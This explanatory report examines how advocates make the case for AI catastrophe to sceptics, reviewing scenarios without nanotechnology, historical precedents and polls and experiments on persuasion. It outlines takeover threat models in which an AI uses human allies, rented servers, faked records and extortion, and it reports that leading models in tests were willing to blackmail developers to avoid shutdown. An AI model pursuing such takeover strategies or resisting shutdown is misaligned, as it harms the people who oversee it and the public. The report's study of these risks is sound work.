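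| Premise removed | What makes AI dangerous instead | Doubt it helps with most | Doubt it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology, self-improvement, superhuman persuasion | Speed, memory and planning | That AI could win | That it would turn harmful |
| Intelligence far above human | Huge numbers of copies | That AI could become capable enough, and that it could win | That it would turn harmful |
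| Sudden takeover by one system | Gradual dependence, and training that rewards influence-seeking | That it would turn harmful | That people would fail to correct course in time |
| Misalignment | The power AI gives its users | That it would turn harmful | That AI could become so capable |

None of these versions does much to persuade a listener who ranks AI below climate change. Karnofsky comes closest, saying that he would still be working on poverty if unemployment and propaganda were the worst AI could cause, and that he changed fields because very few things could end civilisation for good.

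### "How would it?" and "how could it?"

A doubter who asks how an AI would take over may want a prediction of what it would do, or may want to know whether there is any way it could. Nobody knows which method an AI would use, just as a weak chess player can't predict a grandmaster's moves. But one workable example is enough to show that an AI could take over.

Doubters usually want to know how AI could cause a disaster, not how it would. After Yudkowsky gave a TED talk, Chris Anderson, who runs the conference, asked him to paint one or two possibilities. Yudkowsky replied that if you sent the design of an air conditioner back to the 11th century, the people who built it would still be surprised when cold air came out, because they wouldn't know the law of nature behind it. This is a good answer to the question of how AI would do it, but it gives someone who asked how AI could do it nothing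 to check. Ricón says the comparison works only if AI discovers physics unknown to us, and he thinks we roughly know the physics that matters. He does expect surprises in software, where hackers once took over phones by hiding a small computer inside an image file.

When a listener doubts that an AI could do something, the best examples are things humans already do, because nobody can call them impossible. If someone asks how an AI without hands could make ice cubes, the advocate can answer that it could order an ice machine online and pay somebody to plug it in. This answer doesn't require any mention of superior intelligence. For damage to physical equipment, the advocate can cite Stuxnet, malicious software that made Iranian centrifuges tear themselves apart and could spread to machines with no internet connection. A listener can look that up in a minute. By contrast, Ricón observes that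 most people would rather continue to think AI risk is fake than read *Nanosystems*.

This method is limited because each example proves only its own step. Criminals have extorted millions of dollars from a meat company, but there is no precedent for extorting the whole world. An advocate who gives ten such examples has shown that each feat is possible, but still has to argue that one system could do all ten without anyone stopping it.

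### Precedents from history

Other advocates use older examples. Pizarro and a few hundred Spaniards captured the Inca emperor and brought down a state of millions. Cortés defeated the Aztecs with a small expedition. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and ended up ruling much of India. These examples help with someone who says that billions of people could not lose to a newcomer that starts with almost nothing.

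Historical conquests such as Pizarro's and Cortés's are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Pizarro arrived during a civil war and after an epidemic, and Cortés had allies among the peoples the Aztecs ruled. An AI might find similar divisions, but these precedents don't show that it could succeed without them. A list of famous conquests also leaves out the expeditions that failed. And because the conquerors wanted the labour of the people they conquered, the precedents are much better evidence for loss of control than for extinction.

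The blogger Scott Alexander used Hitler to show how far a persuasive speaker can get. Ricón points out that Hitler was talking to a country that already felt humiliated, and that his own programme came from the same feeling. Ricón doubts that any amount of skill could have convinced that country that paperclips were the only thing worth making.

Precedents work better when they are used to rebut one narrow claim that something would never happen. When people say nobody would hand such power to a machine, Nielsen mentions the Soviet Dead Hand, a system designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders were dead. When people say nobody wants to end the world, he describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 people and whose leaders made chemical and biological weapons to bring on the apocalypse.

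*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026) proposes removing human competence from the story as well. It points out that most takeover stories need a brilliant AI because they assume reasonably capable defenders. Its alternative has an AI only slightly better than people at the relevant tasks, officials who order a company to turn off its safety checks, and volunteers who help the AI because they find it exciting. One of its real examples is a bug at OpenAI that reversed a training signal and pushed a model towards the most sexually explicit text possible while the team was asleep. Few listeners will doubt that such a mistake could happen. But a commenter noted that a weaker AI is also much less likely to kill everyone. It might instead cause a disaster that wrecks the chip factories, halts AI research and leaves survivors.

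### Yudkowsky's objection to substitutes

When a reader suggested that Yudkowsky talk about ten engineered pandemics a month instead of molecular machines, he answered that pandemics could not replace nanotechnology in his argument. An AI needs people to keep its computers running. If it killed them before it had its own industry, it would lose its electricity and spare parts, so it would have no reason to kill them yet. Nanotechnology was in the argument to supply that industry. He was willing to use biology for the same purpose, and suggested that an AI might redesign algae, which are already tiny solar-powered factories that copy themselves.

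Ricón, who is skeptical of nanobots, agrees about the pandemic. In his scenario, the AI would at first need people to obtain physical resources for it, so it would not start by causing a pandemic, though it might threaten to.

Other readers tried to fix the substitute story. One had told doubters about a pandemic in which the AI has a drug that holds off the disease without curing it, and gives the drug only to the workers it needs. The reader had tried this version on fewer than ten people and thought it sounded less like science fiction to them. Another proposed ordinary robots. Yudkowsky replied that a moderately smart system could not use existing robots to rebuild a collapsed economy, though he expected a superintelligence could.

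That reply makes his objection narrower than it first appears. An advocate can leave out nanotechnology and keep superintelligence, or leave out both, as Karnofsky does, by having people fill the economy with AI and robots before anything goes wrong. A scenario in which an AI of modest ability kills everyone next year doesn't work, because nobody would be left to run the power stations the AI needs.

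Yudkowsky also worries that familiar scenarios invite familiar defences. He fears that listeners will think of films in which the heroes beat the plague and hunt down the AI's hiding place, when he wants them to understand that in reality they would just fall over dead. Nielsen imagines a cultist who asks a superintelligence for a deadly virus, and works through a sceptic's replies. The sceptic says that the makers will train the AI to refuse, that such a virus may not be biologically possible, that anyone could find the same information online, and that hardly anybody wants to end the world. Nielsen answers each of these. The reply he calls the best is that humanity will prevent the attack in other ways, by controlling laboratory equipment, screening orders for genetic material and using the police. He grants that this approach has usually worked and will go on working in the short term,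 but answers that AI may advance faster than institutions can adapt. The argument then depends on very fast progress, which is one of the unfamiliar premises that a familiar scenario was meant to avoid.

Some advocates would still count that conversation as a success. A listener who proposes screening genetic orders has stopped denying that AI can affect the physical world and started discussing what to do about it. That is a good result if the advocate wants better screening, but not if the advocate thinks only a halt to AI development would be enough, because the listener now believes in a fix that the advocate thinks won't work.

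### Details that authors hold back

Doubters want detailed scenarios, but the people who could write them have reasons not to. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, lists three "persuasion paradoxes". The most direct way to convince someone that extinction is possible is to describe a workable path to it, but most people who could do this are reluctant to, which he thinks is wise. A strong enough argument would also lead people to act and prevent the outcome it predicted. And any path that a person can describe today can be found without superhuman intelligence.

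If someone explains how AI could cause a catastrophe by pointing to things humans already do, the listener can reply that the danger is human and AI adds nothing. Nielsen responds that people who want to end the world have mostly been incompetent, and that AI could supply the competence they lack.

Ricón's essay shows how withholding details out of caution weakens the argument. He searched the forums where people discuss AI risk for accounts of how an AI might produce a biological weapon, and was surprised to find almost nothing. He seems to have taken the silence for neglect, and wrote that it would be great if someone tried a test attack. Some of the silence was probably deliberate, but a doubter can't tell deliberate silence from neglect, and a person with no argument would also say "I know how but I won't tell you."

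There are real reasons for caution, though. Nielsen describes how Ted Taylor, an American nuclear weapons designer, told the writer John McPhee that he knew of a bomb design so simple that he was unwilling to explain it. McPhee published the remark, which prompted at least two people to work out plausible designs, even though Taylor had revealed only that such a design existed. In other cases publishing has helped. Scientists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of normal molecules, came to fear that immune systems would not recognise the bacteria. They explained the danger in the journal *Science* and publicly gave up the work. They were warning the few people able to do the work, which is rarely true of someone writing a scenario to persuade the public.

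A reasonable compromise is to give details only for the steps that wouldn't help anyone do harm. Karnofsky goes into detail about rented servers, human allies and faked work records, but mentions biological weapons only by name. This won't satisfy a listener who wants to see the last step, but it answers one who thinks software can't get anything done in the world.

### Science fiction that has become ordinary

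An advocate who wants to avoid strange premises also has to keep checking which ones are still strange. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps*, a forum post from February 2026, reports that the median AI researcher surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple functions in the programming language Python until 2027, and that by December 2024 AI was writing between 11% and 31% of all new Python code. An advocate who talked about AI programmers in 2022 was asking listeners to accept a forecast, but many listeners have since used AI to write code.

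Ricón's own doubts also look weaker now. In August 2022 he wrote that an AI with a concept of itself was "still nowhere to be seen", and that he expected this to continue. *The simple case for AI catastrophe in four steps* reports that in many test situations almost all leading models were willing to try blackmailing their developers to avoid being shut down. A staged test doesn't prove that a model has a concept of itself in his sense, but the advocate no longer has to start from an imaginary example. Self-improvement, which he removed as science fiction, also sounds less far-fetched now that AI can write code about as well as a professional, although helping with AI research differs from the runaway process he had in mind.

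The post ends by arguing that none of its premises is exotic, which is mostly true. But to explain how humanity might die as a side effect of an AI's plans, it suggests that data centres might run better without an atmosphere. It seems quite hard to describe how humanity would die without using an exotic example like this.

The premises about what AI can do in the physical world have changed least. The same post described the AI of early 2026 as limited in this respect, and no one has yet seen an industry that runs without any people. Yudkowsky says an AI must have such an industry before it can do without us, and this is what Ricón was least sure an AI could build. An advocate who leaves out nanotechnology should expect the hardest questions to be about robots, factories and power stations.

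## Which arguments change how likely people think a catastrophe is?

Ricón, Karnofsky, Christiano and Nielsen each removed a premise that doubters tend to reject, but none of them tested the result on doubters. Others have run such tests since late 2022, most of them small. They usually ask people how likely an AI catastrophe is, show them an argument, article or talk, and ask again. None of these studies compared the same argument with and without nanotechnology, so they don't directly answer leplen's question. They do suggest that a single argument usually doesn't move someone very far.

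### Ten arguments and one about music

In 2024 Katja Grace and Nathan Young wrote up ten AI risk arguments for AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, and polled Americans about them. At first they only wanted to know whether the arguments they found weakest would also fail with the public. The results confused them, so they ran four rounds in all, with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main round. Grace reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024) and called the poll "small and scrappy".

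Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a second estimate. Some participants instead read a control text, which Grace and Young introduced, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity. Its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production.

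The table groups the texts by how well they raised people's estimates. The example objections come from AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*.

| Argument | What it claims | An objection to it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human non-alignment | AI may give some people the power to create a future that others would find catastrophic | This applies to anything that gives people power | Top group |
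| Catastrophic tools | AI will speed up other dangerous technologies and put them in more hands | Such technologies may not be feasible soon, even with AI | Top group |
| Loss of control via speed | Events will move too fast for people to make real choices | AI may also speed up human decisions | Top group |
| Second species | People dominate other animals through superior abilities, and AI will have abilities superior to ours | Elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not clearly dominated them | Middle group |
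| Competent non-aligned agents | AI will have goals that conflict with human welfare, and the competence to achieve them | AI may not tend to have goals that are bad for people | Middle group |
| Loss of control via inferiority | People will hand over most decisions because AI makes them better | People already use software far better than they are without losing power | Middle group |
| Powerful black boxes | Nobody understands how these systems work inside, so bad surprises are likelier | The harm may not be large enough to threaten humanity | Bottom group |
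| Large impacts | AI will change a great deal, and large changes bring large risks | Electricity has large impacts too | Bottom group |
| Multi-agent dynamics | AI will intensify competition that hurts everyone | AI's effect on competition is unclear | Bottom group |
| Music (control) | AI may contribute a lot to music production | None | Bottom group |
| Expert opinion | Experts put a substantial probability on extinction or something similar | These experts have no record of forecasting distant events | Last |

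The arguments that did best are about people getting too much power, more dangerous tools or too little time to think. Arguments about AI as a rival came next, including "competent non-aligned agents", which is close to the standard case. This fits the Quinnipiac finding that more Americans worry about people misusing AI than about AI acting alone, and gives some support to Nielsen's decision to build a case that doesn't depend on rogue AI.

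This is only weak support, though. If Grace and Young divided the 500 people evenly among the eleven texts, each text had about 45 readers. Overall, 65% of participants gave the same answer twice, 20% raised their estimate and 15% lowered it. An argument's place in the ranking therefore depends on roughly 16 people who changed their answers, some of whom lowered them. The overall rise is also uncertain. If everyone who changed their answer had chosen the direction by coin toss, a gap at least this large between the numbers raising and lowering their estimates would appear about 7% of the time.

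The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. Two of them did worse at raising estimates than the text about AI changing music, and participants rated only two as more compelling than that text. People may have agreed that AI will change music without being alarmed by it. Either way, a listener's saying that an argument was compelling gives an advocate little evidence that it raised the listener's estimate. One participant, for example, rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%.

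The answer format also affected people's estimates. Some participants typed a number, others moved a slider, and others pressed a button for a range such as 5–25%. Slider users changed their estimates much more often in both directions, probably because it's hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. Button users gave lower estimates from the start. Young thinks the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers look acceptable. The average first estimate was 24% and the median 11%, but those figures partly reflect the mix of formats.

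Grace was surprised that the argument from expert opinion failed, because people often cite experts when they defend concern about extinction. The wording probably explains much of the failure. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* gives 5% as an example of a "substantial" probability. More than half the participants had already given a higher number, so they learned from the argument that experts were less worried than they were. A doubter who started at 1% might have raised their estimate after reading the same sentence. The result is therefore poor evidence that expert warnings fail with doubters, though some listeners distrust the experts for other reasons.

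### What 1.3 points means to a doubter

A rise of 1.3 percentage points is tiny for most people but could be substantial for a doubter. The standard measure of how strong a piece of evidence is for someone is the factor by which it multiplies their odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Going from 2% to 3.3% multiplies a person's odds by about 1.7 (from 2/98 to 3.3/96.7), while going from 20% to 21.3% multiplies them by only about 1.08.

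| First estimate | Factor by which a 1.3-point rise multiplies the odds | Second estimate if the odds rise by a factor of 1.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.67 | 3.3% |
| 5% | 1.28 | 8% |
| 20% | 1.08 | 29% |
| 50% | 1.05 | 63% |

An average in percentage points therefore mostly reflects changes among people who were already fairly worried. Suppose an argument moves half of an audience from 2% to 3.3% and leaves the other half unmoved. The average rises by only 0.65 points. Another argument that leaves doubters unmoved but takes one person in ten from 20% to 33% raises the average by the full 1.3 points. An advocate who chose by the average would pick the wrong argument for a doubting audience. The averages in the AI Impacts poll can't show which of these happened, but anyone could check using the data Grace and Young shared.

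People told Coleman and colleagues that they would make preventing extinction the top priority if they thought the chance of it was around 30%. By the same arithmetic, moving a listener from 2% to 30% means multiplying the odds by 21, which would take about six independent arguments that each multiplied them by 1.67. But AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments often rely on the same scenarios and evidence, so presenting the whole list would probably achieve much less than the multiplication suggests.

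### Objections left standing and objections answered

In the first round of the AI Impacts poll, each argument had counterarguments listed under it. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Many of those who lowered their estimates said they had found the argument fairly compelling. Grace and Young removed the counterarguments for the second and fourth rounds, and estimates in those rounds rose overall.

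Chance alone would rarely produce a split as lopsided as 21 to 7. But Grace and Young compared separate rounds instead of randomly assigning people within one round to see the objections or not, so the rounds may have differed in other ways. Forty people is also a small sample for a rule about two-sided messages.

The result fits findings on other subjects. In experiments outside advertising, speakers who raise an objection and answer it are usually slightly more persuasive than speakers who never mention it, and those who raise it but don't answer it are usually slightly less persuasive. Plausibly, an answer helps with listeners who already had the objection in mind, while an unanswered objection gives other listeners a new reason to doubt. The AI Impacts texts put the objections last and answered none of them. A reader of the post suggested following each counterargument with a response,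 which might reverse the result again or, more hopefully, leave only the effect of the argument itself.

Some of the objections in the table are good, and a reader who lowers their estimate of the risk after seeing them may be reasoning well. If an advocate hides an objection because they can't answer it, listeners' estimates will be higher, but the listeners won't be better informed.

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to answering the objections. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, gave a 13-minute talk. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments and common questions to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. One counterargument from Kestin was that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human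 values better than earlier kinds of AI would have.

In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026), 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 stayed in the same range. Average confidence in the estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale.

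The respondents were not doubters, since they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "everyone dies" in the title, and 93% already agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They were also asked to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their estimates. Another 40 people answered before the event but not after it, and that group would include anyone who left early because the talk annoyed them.

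The event shows that a sympathetic audience can become more worried after nearly an hour of argument and questions, even when it hears the case against. That should reassure an advocate who fears that mentioning any objection will undo the argument. But the event doesn't show that answering objections helped, because no comparison group heard Soares without Kestin's challenges.

### Articles, videos and the tone of the message

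*Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) summarises the first study by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of such risks. Alexia Georgiadis showed real journalism, either articles or videos, to ten groups of 50 people in the United States and the Netherlands. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos worked better than articles.

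The second study, in April 2023, tested seven items on 350 Americans. The average estimate rose most, by 11 points, among people who read Yudkowsky's essay in *Time*, which called for shutting AI development down and even mentioned molecular manufacturing as something an AI might achieve. A milder *Time* essay by Barten and Yampolskiy raised the average by only about 4 points. This is some evidence that strange claims don't make people stop listening, but only 50 people read each essay, and the two differed in many other ways.

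Another result from the study raises doubts about all of these figures. A Fox News video about the White House's response to concerns about AI raised the average estimate by about 8 points, roughly as much as an item from *The Economist* on how to stop AI going rogue. People who see something alarming and then answer the same question again can guess what the researcher hopes to find, which psychologists call a demand effect. The Observatory had no control group that answered twice without seeing anything relevant, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from this effect. For several items the median also moved much less than the average, which suggests that a few people raised their estimates by a lot.

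Noah Wilson's pilot study is even more open to demand effects. He gave each of 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family, one of four short texts. One reported what experts think, one explained how AI can take its goals too literally, one compared humanity to an eight-year-old hiring someone to run a trillion-dollar company, and one told a story about gradually losing control. Afterwards he asked how the reading had changed their concern, and 79% said they were more concerned. He had no earlier answers to compare these with, and his friends and family may have been reluctant to tell him that his text hadn't affected them.

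Wilson's story about losing control gradually had the highest average score and the explanation of literal goals the lowest, but differences of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.18). He also misreads an effect size of 0.228 as proof that reading the texts had a moderate impact on concern. It measures how much the four texts differed from each other, so it can't show that any of them affected concern.

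Three larger, more careful studies found mostly modest effects. Johanna, in *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk*, describes an experiment for a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk: a frightening one, a hopeful one, and one that moved from fear to hope. Participants then rated the existential risk from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high).

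The frightening article raised the ratings most. In its group, 9% chose "extremely high", against 2% of the control group, and the share who chose "extremely low" was a third of the control group's. The second figure is probably the most useful for an advocate facing doubters, because it covers the lowest rating and comes from a comparison with a control group. But readers found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset the effect of fear. Johanna used only one article for each tone, so another difference between the articles may explain the result, and she warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

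The frightening article's lead didn't extend to support for regulation, which all three articles increased. The hopeful article had the highest average support, but the differences between the three were not significant. Willingness to act may follow a third pattern, since *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising people.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about AI as an existential threat, and a control group saw none. The headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale, also used in the third experiment, the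 rise was 0.31 points and was no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. Five headlines are very little exposure, so even a small effect is notable, but participants still rated AI's immediate harms as more likely than a catastrophe.

The last of the three, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), mainly tested whether describing AI as though it thinks and decides affects how people see it. The style made little or no difference to the 718 people who read neutral explanations of AI written one way or the other. Another 97 people, who read excerpts from articles about catastrophic risks, came away with a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing can make it safe.

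The answers about whether people might lose control of AI matter most for this report's question, but they were inconclusive. A long packet of warnings made people think worse of AI without clearly convincing them that humans might lose control of it. Hou and colleagues also asked different questions about control and testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so part of the drop in confidence about testing could come from the difference in questions.

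None of these reading experiments retested participants weeks later. Otto mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects lasted. At that rate, the 6.8-point rise in the Observatory's first study would shrink to 3.4 points. Outside these experiments, the Observatory has repeatedly asked Americans to name three events that could cause human extinction within a century, without mentioning AI. The share who named AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 12% in April 2023, 15% a year later and 24% in the latest survey. In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto calls this a rough measure and doesn't put much weight on the 24% itself. Still, the rise suggests that news about AI may change opinion more over a few years than an advocate's choice of article does.

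### People who already know the arguments

At Harvard, the talk had the most effect on newcomers. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, 22% raised theirs. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered them, but that group is too small to tell us much. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people who were surprised by the talk may have underestimated how much they knew beforehand.

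Severin Field reached a different conclusion about familiarity in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, his survey of 111 AI experts. The experts who knew the least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Among experts who knew little about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors), 41% agreed that people can always just turn an AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the idea well. Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not having read the literature.

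That may be true of some experts, but the survey can't establish it. People who worry about AI have more reason to read about the danger, and safety researchers, who made up 9% of the sample, know the vocabulary from their work. One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals will seek the same things, such as survival. The correlation between knowing this term and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was only 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers. At Harvard, people who knew more about the arguments didn't start with higher estimates.

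Field also gave each expert one of four readings. Three were warnings, one each by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner's was a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth reading was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither extinction nor AI as capable as people. The experts found Russell's explanation the most plausible. One complained that a reading extrapolated "naively from a graph", and another saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

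No reading changed the experts' views by a statistically significant amount, though they shifted slightly towards concern. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each reading, so Field could have detected only a large effect. About 10% of the people he contacted replied, and those who found the subject silly had little reason to answer. For an advocate speaking to engineers, the complaints are probably more useful than the ranking, because they show which step in the argument failed to convince the reader.

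The Forecasting Research Institute has given informed sceptics far more than one article to read. In a tournament it ran earlier, specialists and forecasters tried to persuade each other about threats to humanity, and the two sides disagreed widely about AI. To follow up, the institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting contests. The two groups read, argued and held video calls for eight weeks in April and May 2023, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*).

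The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention after the release of GPT-4, which had little to do with the debate. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. These results are the best evidence against the idea that doubters would change their minds if they knew the arguments, although the group of doubters was small and unusual.

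The sceptics' median forecast gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But they expected the world to change slowly, thought that killing every human might remain hard even for an advanced AI, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The standard case is an argument of that kind. They said they would pay more attention to demonstrations, such as an independent evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. Even so, the two groups expected that learning whether an evaluator had found this would close only about 5% of the gap between them.

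These estimates are more than three years old and don't show what forecasters think of current AI. Rosenberg and colleagues have since published the project in a journal as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025). The institute has also begun to score the original tournament, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Once the questions about 2030 have answers, the institute plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about long-term risks. If they do, both sides will have a better reason to change their minds than they had in 2023.

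Some of the sceptics already thought the danger should be taken seriously. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% chance of most people dying should get the same policy response as a 25% chance. With listeners like these, an advocate could stop arguing about the probability and discuss what to do.

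## Which AI harms move people to act?

An advocate who stops arguing about the probability of extinction still has to get people to act on the risk. Campaigners want signatures, letters to politicians and votes. Since late 2025, two teams have compared AI harms by how strongly each one seems to move people towards such actions, and extinction came last both times. The two studies give less support than the rankings suggest for talking to the public about jobs, children or data centres instead, which some campaigners have concluded they should do.

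### How the forced-choice test worked

Philip Trippenbach, Isabella Scala and two colleagues published the first comparison in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. Trippenbach and Scala are from the Seismic Foundation, a group that tries to raise public concern about AI. In October 2025, the team tested 18 short messages on 1,063 American adults, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four messages at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

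Survey researchers use this method, known as maximum difference scaling, because people who rate messages one at a time tend to rate nearly all of them highly. Each question also reveals several preferences. Suppose someone sees messages about jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and picks jobs as most compelling and extinction as least. The researcher then knows this person's preference in five of the six possible pairs, all except children against inequality. Each message appeared about three times per person and roughly 3,500 times in the whole survey.

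The simplest way to score a message is to subtract its losses from its wins and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared ten times, won four times and lost once would score 0.3. Every question has one winner and one loser, so the scores average about zero, and some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are excellent.

The method therefore compares messages only with each other. Take two imaginary respondents:

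| Message | Chance that Ann signs a petition after reading it | Chance that Ben signs |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 60% | 4% |
| Children | 58% | 3% |
| Inequality | 56% | 2% |
| Extinction | 54% | 1% |

Ann and Ben would give exactly the same answers, even though the extinction message works almost as well on Ann as the best one does and no message works on Ben. The ranking also can't show whether either of them became more willing to sign after reading the messages. To learn that, Trippenbach and colleagues would have needed a comparison group that read no messages, and an actual petition. They had neither, although they aimed to find out which messages would make people most likely to take action.

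A theme can come last in such a test and still raise support for regulation, as the articles about existential risk did in the Oxford experiment.

### What came top, and how firmly

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, followed by messages about children. Those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. The abstract of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* calls existential risk the worst theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

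In the same project's focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the danger as a political issue. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or otherwise protect their position. Someone who thinks this way might well pick the jobs message as the most compelling of four and then respond by retraining rather than taking political action.

The messages about children may be a safer choice, since all three scored about equally well. In the mental health theme, a first-person line about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" did so badly that it pulled down the theme's average, which was about zero without it. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that the theme matters more than how a campaigner presents it, but with three messages per theme, one bad message can change a theme's rank.

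The test also gives little evidence about which arguments work. A short message can't take a listener through the steps from capability to misalignment to loss of control, so the survey can't show whether Karnofsky's case works better than Christiano's. Nor does it show that people turn away from catastrophe in general. An AI-designed weapon of mass destruction could also be catastrophic, and that theme beat inequality and mental health. That theme did best with Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

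### Three explanations for the low score

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages with three ideas from psychology. People avoid thinking about their own death. When a message reminds them of it, they tend to dismiss the message and cling to what they already believed. They also underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario such as *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, feels unrealistic to them.

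The third idea is that people engage with things they can relate to, and nobody has experienced "being disassembled at a molecular level by swarms of nanomachines". This objection applies even to listeners who know no chemistry, unlike leplen's objection to nanotechnology.

The test doesn't show whether these explanations are right, because it didn't measure how much a message made people think about death, how well they understood growth, or how personal they found the danger. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they have no direct experimental evidence for the explanations in the case of AI.

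Some of their results are hard to explain if people avoid reminders of death. In the focus groups, participants kept bringing up Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, two American teenagers who killed themselves after becoming attached to chatbots. Few subjects could remind a parent of death more forcefully, yet the children's theme came second. Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death.

Personal relevance explains the results better, but only if "personal" is defined broadly. The messages about jobs and children did best with people aged 65 and over, many of whom have retired. People without children ranked the children's messages second. These respondents may have been thinking of grandchildren or nephews. If so, a danger can be personally relevant without threatening the listener directly. Trippenbach and colleagues most want campaigners to approach two groups, one of which they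 named "World Guardians". Its members feel fairly secure at work, worry about future generations, and vote and sign petitions at high rates.

Direct experience of AI may not change people's views much either. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes an experiment by Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv on more than 1,500 workers, some of whom worked for a human manager and others for an "AI boss". Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to their views on using AI in government decisions, while factual information about the technology changed opinions significantly. That question is very different from whether AI could cause extinction, but the experiment is one of the few tests of whether people need to experience AI themselves before they change their minds about it.

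Trippenbach and colleagues also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which moved American opinion on nuclear war even though its viewers had never lived through one. They reply that viewers had seen photographs of Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War. That is plausible, but it suggests that pictures and other people's stories can make a danger feel real, and an advocate can supply stories.

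### A trial with a real petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, set out to measure action more directly. In a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support projects, it noted that majorities worry about AI and want stronger regulation, but few of them join a campaign. The lab planned to have different groups read about different AI harms, then measure what they intended to do and whether they took a real step such as signing a petition.

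*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by a technology founder who wants campaigners to stop leading with extinction, describes the results of a lab's trial. The figures here come from the post, not the lab's own report. The lab ran the randomised, preregistered trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. On its index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, lost jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

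This design is better than the American one for learning what moves people, because random assignment lets the lab compare the effects of different harms. But the index is hard to interpret. A top score of exactly 100 suggests that the lab scaled the results to give the most effective harm that score, which can make small differences look large. If, hypothetically, 23% of readers signed at a score of zero and 30% signed at 100, a score of 14 would mean that about 24% signed. Environmental harms would still rank first, but the low score for extinction wouldn't mean that the argument was useless.

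The petition figure doesn't settle this, because the founder gives one number for the whole trial and none for each harm. Even with a number for each harm, small differences might not mean much. If the trial kept to the eight groups in the proposal, each had about 430 people, and a gap of less than about six percentage points between two groups in the share who signed could easily be chance.

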